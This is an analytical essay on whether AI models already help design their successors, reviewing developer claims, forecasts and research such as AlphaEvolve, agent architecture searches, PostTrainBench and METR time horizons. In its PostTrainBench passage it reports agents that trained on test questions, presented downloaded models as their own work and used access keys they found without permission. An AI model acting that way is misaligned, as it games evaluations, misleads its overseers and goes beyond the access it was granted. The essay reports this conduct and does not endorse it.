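OpenAI made almost the same claim six weeks before MiniMax. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it described its new coding model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". By November the head of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, was attributing part of his laboratory's recent gains to models' work on their successors. The large developers therefore mostly agree that models already help, but they disagree with each other and with outsiders about when this help will amount to independent research by the models and how much that will change.

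### Developers who say it has begun

The GPT-5.3-Codex announcement gives more concrete examples than MiniMax's. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns during it. Codex also analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt the scaffold and to find out why the system so rarely reused stored calculations. During the launch, the model also adjusted the number of chips to match traffic.

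Most of this is work that people planned and the model carried out, but in one example the model went slightly further and chose how to measure a result. A researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn. The model came up with several simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far the task had advanced. It then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. Choices about measurement influence which changes a developer keeps. OpenAI gives no example of the model suggesting a new architecture or training method.

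Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex also worked on later versions of the same model. By the time an early version can debug anything, people have normally settled the architecture and finished most of the pretraining, so it is too late for the model to influence the largest decisions about its own design. It could still influence those decisions for the next model.

OpenAI says its team was "blown away" by how much Codex sped up its own development, but it gives no figure, and the test results don't measure the speedup. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex by 26.5 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, and by 13.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but by only 0.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI also credits research projects that had been going on for months or years across the company.

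The Decoder compared OpenAI's claim with MiniMax's in March and traced the idea back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2003 he described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. More recent systems, such as Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine, don't require a proof. They let agents modify their own code and keep the variants that perform best. MiniMax's loop of a hundred rounds works similarly. Such systems are far easier to build than Schmidhuber's, but their quality is limited by the tests used to select the variants.

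Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, made a stronger claim about results. He attributed both the recent jump in capabilities and the faster releases to self-improvement, according to Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves"), the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a major factor. RSI here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

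This statement matters more than a similar one from MiniMax would, because he runs research at DeepMind, which was near the top of the rankings when he made it. But he gave another explanation in the same interview. He said that the laboratory had not become good overnight, and that six or seven months earlier it had worked out which investments it needed and "made the right bets", which then succeeded one by one. Both explanations may be true, since agents can help a good bet succeed sooner. Without a figure for either, nobody outside the laboratory can tell how much of the gain came from the agents.

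The pace of Google's releases is weak evidence that its models are helping to build their successors. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants of one generation, which Morris describes as tuned to different balances of speed and depth. Kavukcuoglu also had investors to reassure, because a month earlier Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

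Kavukcuoglu was more specific on DeepMind's own podcast on 19 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports him as saying that agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Google hasn't disclosed how large that part is, whereas MiniMax has given a figure for M4, 15 per cent of its post-training research compute. An agent with its own compute may be choosing what to test, which is closer to proposing experiments than running them on request is. But Kavukcuoglu also said that DeepMind was still far from a complete loop, in which systems would develop one generation after another without people. In October DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its progress, and about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed people to steer or contribute.

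If "taking part" means carrying out work, Xue was predicting something that OpenAI had already announced. If it means proposing designs, these statements don't settle whether it has happened yet, because neither company has named an important design idea that came from a model.

### OpenAI's two dates

Unlike Xue in the transcript, OpenAI has also put dates on what comes next. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes both targets and adds that Altman called them the "core thrust" of the company's research programme.

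On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The company said it was making "strong progress" towards the second target and kept the date. Altman repeated the claim about the intern at OpenAI's developer conference later that month (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

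OpenAI both set this target and judged whether it had met it, but it has published much of the evidence, more than MiniMax has.

| What OpenAI measured | Mid-August 2026 | Why it may overstate the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Long runs can produce little |
| Median researcher's use of agents | Over $600 a day at customer prices | Cost is not value |
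| Use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 a day | Cost is not value |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since records began in January 2025 | Available compute grew too |

OpenAI's running-time figure counts the hours for which its agents ran, converted into eight-hour days. The figure of 3.1 such days per human workday equals about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked, so this is a large change. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presents the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, but running time doesn't show how much useful research the agents produced.

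OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the work.

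This is consistent with agents carrying out research but seldom directing it, although the measure exaggerates the contrast. OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than the code that follows from it. An agent could suggest a new form of attention in a paragraph and then write ten thousand lines of code to test it, and the suggestion would hardly affect the count. The number of suggestions that researchers adopted would be a better measure of how much agents direct research, but OpenAI did not publish it.

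The figures on supervision are harder to discount. When agents successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of them. OpenAI's intern is supposed to manage some tasks that take days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so the figures don't contradict that goal, but the intern evidently still needs supervision. OpenAI itself says that people "still set our research priorities", judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

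The intern carries out assigned tasks, but reaching the 2028 target would require a different kind of ability. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Success with the intern is therefore some reason to trust OpenAI's forecasting, but not much evidence that the researcher will arrive on time. Agents could get steadily better at longer tasks without learning which research questions are worth the computing power.

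The date might also slip because OpenAI chooses to go more slowly. The company writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", meaning self-improvement that stays faithful to human intentions, and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued the same day that the hard part is automating research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He expects progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence there is in monitoring. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, observers will need to know whether OpenAI failed to build one or chose to delay it.

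If the doubtful "one to two years" in Xue's prediction is right, the period ends in late April 2028, a month after OpenAI's target. OpenAI's forecast is much more demanding. One adopted design suggestion would be enough to prove Xue right, and that ought to happen well before a model can run a research programme. On OpenAI's timetable, Xue's prediction is roughly on time if he meant an automated researcher, but rather cautious if he meant a model that occasionally produces a useful suggestion.

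The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, went further than Xue in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario has an AI surpassing the best human programmers early in 2027, and AI systems doing research drive most of the leading laboratory's progress by the end of that year. Models would be doing far more than making suggestions months before Xue's period ends. The group lengthened its timelines before the end of 2025, so the scenario is a better guide to the order in which it expects these steps than to their dates. Its argument resembles Xue's in expecting AI to master coding first and then speed up AI research, which consists largely of coding.

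### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: fast models, slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect models to keep improving quickly, but expect the effects on society to arrive much more slowly. They set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), where they also announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL.

They see advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits, but expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but in need of serious reform. They also argue that society needs many defences against AI's risks, and that alignment (making models act as people intend) is only one of them. They consider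 resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for the thesis about slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the title doesn't mean that they expect little from AI, as some readers think. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

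The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between an ability and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing model development as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously and think too few people do.

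Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An optimist may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, while a sceptic replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic that trials cause the delay, then ask what could shorten it, such as simulated testing or a different approach to regulation. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, so they are not defending delay for its own sake.

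Kapoor and colleagues put RSI first on their research agenda. They write that they take it seriously "precisely because" their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. Explosive progress would prove their expectations wrong, and they want to find out early if it is coming. They doubt the evidence that other people use, because most tests of progress towards RSI set tasks where success is easy to verify. Models have improved rapidly on these tasks, but the researchers see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones, where nobody can write the marking scheme in advance. In the first results from their own project, CRUX, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by frontier agents. Kapoor and colleagues say that agents cannot *yet* do open-ended AI research, and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

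Kapoor and colleagues' argument suggests that Xue's prediction about successors is early, but not necessarily by much. Proposing a design is more open-ended than carrying out forty training runs, so they would expect it to come later than progress on coding tests suggests. They give no date and don't rule it out. If they are right, his prediction also matters less to how much society would change, because a model could help to design its successor next year while hospitals, courts and schools went on adapting at their usual speed.

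They also dispute the only dated prediction in Xue's transcript, that office work would benefit from a similar feedback effect within one to two years. A program can be checked with tests, but no test settles whether a slide presentation is good, so the gap between verifiable and open-ended work applies directly. Even if models became excellent at making presentations, companies would still have to decide who checks the slides and which jobs to change.

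The argument about bottlenecks is harder to apply to AI laboratories. If outside institutions slow AI, they probably slow AI research least. A laboratory doesn't need a clinical trial to change a learning rate, and its researchers build the tools they use and can adopt new ones within days. They can also test many ideas directly, by checking whether a training run lowers the pretraining loss.

MiniMax's experience suggests that the argument still partly applies there. Yan Junjie blamed M3's weakness on how the company had staffed it, so even a company of a few hundred people, with strong reasons to remove an organisational bottleneck, still had one. MiniMax's trial of a form of attention that needs less compute also showed that an improvement in a model can look easy to verify when it isn't.

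### What other Chinese developers have said

Parts of Xue's view were already familiar in China before his speech. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu held the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing, where several of the best-known people in Chinese AI discussed what would follow pretraining and RL. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the conversation. Much of it was about "autonomous learning", a looser idea than self-evolution that includes both a chatbot adapting to its user and a model improving its own code.

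Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, held the view closest to Xue's. He said autonomous learning was already happening and cited Anthropic's Claude, which he said had written 95 per cent of the code for the Claude project. Yao thinks of an AI system as a model plus the code around it, so a model that improves the code is improving the system. By that standard, M2.7's work on its scaffold would count as self-improvement, even though it did not change the model's weights.

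But Yao expected "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Xue describes a threshold that coding crossed at the end of 2025 and that other fields will cross in turn. Both descriptions might fit the same events, since steady improvement can look like a leap once a tool becomes good enough to rely on. However, if there is a threshold, progress should be clearly faster in the years after it than in the years before, whereas gradual change may never produce a noticeable break.

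Yao also asked what a system should have to do to convince people if a company announced in 2026 or 2027 that it had achieved self-learning. He suggested making large profits from trading, or solving scientific problems that people had failed to solve. Xue's undated prediction would be similarly hard to confirm, because he never describes what a model would have to contribute.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was more cautious about pace. He said progress felt exponential to users but looked linear to the people doing the work. He expected agents to need something like self-improvement, because an agent that works for a long time on a vague instruction has to decide what to do and evolve as it goes. He stressed limited compute as the obstacle. He said American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much and put a great deal of it into next-generation research,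 while serving customers took up most of his own team's compute.

The shortage of chips affects who could make Xue's prediction come true. Agents need chips to run experiments, so a laboratory with little spare compute gains less from having a hundred of them. Xue argued that money and computing power aren't enough to win, but they may still be necessary. Partly because of this shortage, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20 per cent, which he called "very optimistic".

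Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, was sure that 2026 would bring a major change in how people build models. He spoke of machines that criticise themselves and learn what they could do better. But he expected the change to come from people, namely professors who finally had chips and companies that needed new ideas because their heavy spending was bringing smaller returns. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, described a training method that made each token about twice as useful and a new attention design that ran six to ten times as fast. Xue expects future models to suggest changes like these, which ChinaTalk's summary presents as the work of Yang's team.

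In ChinaTalk's translation, none of these speakers predicts that a model will design its successor by a particular date. So Xue's belief that models already help was ordinary at the meeting, but he was unusually confident that they would soon contribute ideas and speed up the whole cycle. MiniMax went further in March, when it predicted development "without human involvement". But the January speakers hadn't yet seen GPT-5.3-Codex or M2.7, either of which might have changed their minds.

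MiniMax's founder, Yan, sounded more measured by November, about six months after Xue's speech. 字母AI's *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？* (2026) ("How can MiniMax achieve AGI?") describes a British podcast in which he said he hoped agents would learn to set their own goals over long tasks and verify the results, and called this their next breakthrough. A model that could propose worthwhile changes to its successor would need a very similar ability.

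### Where the views part

How soon models can **originate designs** depends largely on whether a good research idea is easy to check. If it is, developers can train models to have such ideas much as they trained them to write code, and OpenAI's move from intern to researcher may mainly require more training. If an idea's value shows only at full scale, or only to an experienced judge, Kapoor and colleagues have good reason to expect a delay. Xue assumes that the ability will come with L4 and doesn't discuss how a model would acquire it.

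People who think models are already helping still disagree about **speed**. Kavukcuoglu links that help to faster releases. OpenAI believes its agents are speeding up research, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time. Lin would expect chips to determine how fast progress is. A laboratory could adopt a model's ideas every week without finishing its next model any sooner, and Xue would still be right that models take part in the design.

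People disagree about **human control** partly because they want different things. OpenAI and Google say they intend to keep people involved, and Pachocki would accept slower progress to do so, whereas MiniMax presented development without people as the goal in its March announcement. Kapoor and colleagues say that highly capable models will be widely available, so society can't rely only on a few laboratories being careful. Xue doesn't say whether anyone would have to approve what the model designs.

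## Whether models can originate designs or only carry out people's ideas

Models have found ideas that experts had missed, and Google has used at least one of them in training Gemini. Sceptics reply that this happens mainly where an automatic check shows within minutes or hours whether an idea works. Kapoor and colleagues stress this difference between checkable and open-ended tasks. Designing a large model falls between the two, because researchers can test a design quickly on a small model but need a full training run to learn whether it improves the successor. Much therefore depends on how often ideas that work at small scale also work at full scale.

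### Two searches from 2025

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs. Gemini models alter some of the better ones, and an automatic evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the results, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Only correct programs with high scores go back into the population. The ranking also rewards variety, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), so that the search doesn't settle too early on copies of one solution.

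One of AlphaEvolve's first targets was a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. Google DeepMind reported that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The model proposed this change to the computing systems, and engineers adopted it. If one adopted proposal is enough to fulfil Xue's prediction, it came true almost a year before he made it.

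The suggestion was modest, though, since it did not affect what Gemini learned or how it reasoned. It was also unusually easy to check. A faster kernel has to return the same products as the old one, so the evaluator only needs to compare the answers and time the run.

People also did much of the thinking. They chose the kernel as a target, wrote the first version of the program and decided how to score the results. Setting up the problem can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

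*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers have since applied AlphaEvolve to problems including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compilers. Others have built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method therefore doesn't depend on Google's models. In all these systems, a person still has to define how the results are scored.

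ASI-Arch, from a group of researchers in Shanghai, searched for new model architectures based on linear attention. A model with linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. A memory of fixed size can't hold everything, so the design problem is choosing what to keep.

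*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments in a closed loop and found 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures. The best of them improved on DeltaNet, an earlier human design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, another human design, did. The paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, referred to the program that beat the world's best Go players, and it overstated the results. The group's follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), describes the 105 as the designs that beat DeltaNet in a verification phase. That is about one in seventeen, and beating one baseline is much easier than beating every available design. Any search that tries 1,773 designs will also find some that score well by chance.

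The follow-up gives the same two figures, so it apparently describes the same search rather than a replication. It adds larger-scale tests of five of the designs and new searches for better training data and training algorithms. The system started with about 150 notes taken from 100 papers, so it built on a good deal of human research. The group also had to check that no design gave the model access to later tokens, because a model that could read the token it was meant to predict would predict it very accurately but be useless.

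### A design that held up at larger scale

In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on the same problem, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026). Their AI team had 16 "researchers", all copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had a profile of a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes on its earlier work.

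In each of 80 rounds, one agent studied the team's results and proposed a design, stating why it should help and what result would count against it. A second agent checked the mathematics and a third judged whether the idea was new and worth testing. If the proposal passed, another agent wrote the code, which had to train in less than 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline. The system then trained a model with about 150 million weights from scratch and scored it by

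$$U = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{L_0 - L}{s_L} + \frac{Q - Q_0}{s_Q} + \frac{R - R_0}{s_R}\right)$$

where $L$ is the penalty for predicting text badly, $Q$ is accuracy on common-sense questions and $R$ measures how well the model retrieves a fact from a long text. The zeros mark the scores of the baseline, a recent human design called GDN2, and the $s$ terms put the three measures on a comparable scale. Of the 80 rounds, 63 produced a design that the system could train and score.

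The best design, which the agents reached in round 68, changes how the memory works. GDN2 stores what it has read in a matrix $M$. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$, which acts as an address, and a value $v_t$, which is the content to store. The new design adds a vector $b$, so that, leaving out several refinements, the memory predicts the value as

$$\hat{v}_t = M k_t + b$$

The vector contributes the same amount whatever the key. When the prediction misses, the vector is adjusted first and the matrix learns only the remaining error. For example, if the memory predicts 3 instead of 5 and the vector absorbs half the error, the matrix has to learn only the other half. The vector therefore captures what a whole passage has in common, so the matrix can specialise in details.

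The agents arrived at this in stages. One adapted the vector from a published idea. Another changed what the vector represents, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next revision updated the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but made common-sense answers and retrieval worse. Another agent responded to that result by reversing the order. We would call this design if human colleagues had done it, and human researchers also usually borrow their first idea from earlier work.

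Liu and colleagues then trained 1.3-billion-weight versions of the new design and the baseline. All the figures below come from their full tests. Perplexity is another form of the prediction penalty. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | New design, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
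| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense accuracy | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Artificial retrieval tasks | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Realistic retrieval tasks | Not tested | Not tested | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The design was still better at the larger scale, which is the strongest public evidence here that a model can originate part of an architecture. However, the gain on artificial retrieval fell from four points to less than half a point, while a small loss in common sense became a gain of almost two points. The small test was therefore a reliable guide to whether the design would be better at the larger scale, but not to which abilities it would improve.

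The quick tests used during the search were even less reliable. On those tests, retrieval rose 21 points, from 28.91 to 50 per cent, but the same small model gained only four points in the full test. The agents had been improving scores on a rough substitute for retrieval, and some of the gain was specific to that substitute.

The people running the experiment also influenced what the agents found. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only text prediction, the search produced a different design, which did better on one prediction test and worse on common sense and retrieval. Removing the disciplinary profiles cut the best score from 1.04 to 0.54, and the agents without them made no progress after round 22. Each arrangement appears to have been run only once, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, people chose the problem and invented the organisation in which the agents came up with the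 design.

### Agents that change training

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system, autoresearch, in March 2026. It gives an agent the code for training a small language model on one chip. As Karpathy (2026) explains in the project's description, the agent edits the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improved, and starts again. M2.7's hundred-round loop kept or reverted changes in the same way but changed only the scaffold, whereas autoresearch changes the training that produces a model's weights.

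In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, and it trained 11 per cent faster. The agent came up with these changes itself, as no one had asked for them individually.

A five-minute run favours changes that help early in training, however, and some of those fade or do harm later. A higher learning rate, for example, can speed up the first few minutes but make a long run unstable. The success on the larger model is only slight evidence that the changes would help in a run of several weeks. Autoresearch also measures success only by how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues criticise this because their own search became worse at retrieval when it was scored only on text prediction.

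*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank and colleagues, tests agents on a larger part of the work. An agent gets a base model that has only been pretrained, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. It has to find or make training data, choose a method and train the model to score as high as it can on the benchmark. In March the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, against 51.1 per cent for the official versions that the base models' developers had post-trained.

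Agents had improved by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results for one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the post-training | Function calling | Chat answers | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.00% | 0.42% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.00% | 7.95% | 27.48% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.00% | 28.49% | 30.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.00% | 37.19% | 30.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.50% | 13.57% | 36.48% |
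| Alibaba (official version) | 84.00% | 49.20% | 44.81% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and the official one. The March averages cover more than one base model, so they aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent did better than Alibaba on function calling, which tests whether a model gives correct instructions to other software and can be checked exactly by a program. It did far worse on the quality of chat answers, which needs a judge to assess.

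Comparing agents with official developers is unfair in both directions. The agents train a model for one benchmark at a time, while an official model has to do well on many tasks. But the agents get only ten hours on one chip, far less than the developers had. The scores also have to be checked for cheating. *PostTrainBench* reports that some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model and presented it as their own, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

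An agent makes every choice during PostTrainBench's ten hours without human approval, but it can do well without any new ideas by picking a known recipe and good data. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents can choose sensibly among known options than that they can invent new ones. Part of the recent progress has also come from people telling agents how to work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems built this way. AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, and DataMaster organises the search for data as a tree and records what worked.

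RSI-Dojo produces large numbers of post-training tasks so that developers can train the skill into the model instead of writing it into the scaffold. This is possible because each attempt is scored. If the approach works well, agents should become good at post-training in roughly the way they became good at programming, though only at the parts that the score measures.

### Time horizons, and what METR's tasks leave out

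METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a broader set of skills that AI research needs. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

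$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half. If $k$ were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours.

That average covers a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can safely work alone.

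In METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach about 70 hours by late April 2027 and 700 by late April 2028, the dates that mark the two ends of the doubtful "one to two years" in Xue's prediction. Seven hundred hours is about four months of full-time work, easily enough to develop an idea about attention and test it at small scale.

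The trend has mostly held up under statistical criticism. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it affects the recent part less, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range.

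The content of the tasks is a bigger problem for forecasting design. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The people METR times have no background in the project, whereas research in a laboratory depends on months of earlier conversations and on unwritten knowledge about which results to trust. Above all, somebody has already decided that each of METR's tasks is worth doing, and a model that originates designs would have to decide that for itself. Horizons vary widely even among well-defined tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

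Agents also do worse on the work that companies actually give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR-style time horizons estimated from the same models' general capability scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios compare different kinds of task, so they shouldn't be taken literally, but the direction fits other evidence. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two highest-scoring on its own index, on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

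METR's November report also covers work that depends on judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its researchers score the designs. Evaluation is part of model development, and a good new test needs an idea about what is worth measuring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Presumably a design can be competent enough to pass and still not be one that METR would use.

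Going from clearly bad to borderline in a year is fast, and if that progress continues, models could be proposing useful evaluations within Xue's timeframe. But METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, because each score depends on an expert's opinion.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a design

Theoretical computer science provides a much clearer case of originality. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of laying a cable between each pair of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all.

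Any algorithm has to look at every possible cable, so the best one could hope for is a running time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers already had an algorithm that achieved this by making random choices. Their best algorithm without randomness was slower by a factor that grows with the network but stays below five for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor makes little practical difference, but the problem had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana, spent about two years on it.

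Khanna, Putterman and Song removed it, and they credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as writing that these ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Since the model produced the main ideas here and people did much of the supporting work, it is no longer plausible that models can only carry out people's ideas.

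People had stated the question precisely long ago, though, so the model didn't have to find it, and everybody agreed on what would count as an answer. An expert can check a proof by reading it, without a data centre. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer checks every step, and Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture in that form the same day. A correct proof also answers the question for networks of every size.

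Unlike a proof, a claim that a new attention mechanism will make a better successor is a prediction about what will happen when thousands of chips train a particular model on trillions of tokens. A good result in a model with 150 million weights makes the claim more likely, and one with 1.3 billion makes it more likely still, but neither guarantees the same result at 200 billion. The successor also has to be better at many things, some of which nobody has thought to test. A model can try a thousand proofs, discard those that fail and learn from the rest, but it gets very few attempts at a full-sized design.

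### One change to attention, from suggestion to successor

Suppose an agent had come up with the change to M4's attention, from selecting 16 blocks of 128 earlier tokens to selecting 128 blocks of 16. While reading failed tasks, it might have noticed that the model often missed a short but crucial sentence surrounded by irrelevant text. It might then have suggested that blocks of 128 tokens were too coarse, because the rest of a block could outweigh a single important line.

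A reviewer would first check whether smaller blocks add computation or delays that are easy to overlook. Each token still attends to the same number of earlier ones, but the model also has to select the blocks. A text of a million tokens contains about 7,800 blocks of 128 and 62,500 blocks of 16. If the mechanism scores every block once, selection takes eight times as much computation. Reading many small pieces of memory can also be slower than reading a few large ones. These problems might rule out the idea before any training.

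If it survives, the tests use steadily more compute. The shares of compute in the table follow the usual rule of thumb for pretraining, with MiniMax's M2 pretraining as the full run. The approvals are an example of how a careful company might arrange them.

| Test | Share of the full run's compute | What it has to show | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights, 15 billion tokens | 1/127,000 | Prediction and retrieval improve, in repeated runs | The agent, within a set budget |
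| 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1/2,200 | The gain survives, and long texts work too | A researcher |
| Full-sized model, a further trillion tokens | 1/29 | No loss in reasoning or in long agent tasks | The head of pretraining |
| The successor itself | 1 | The finished model is better | The company's leaders |

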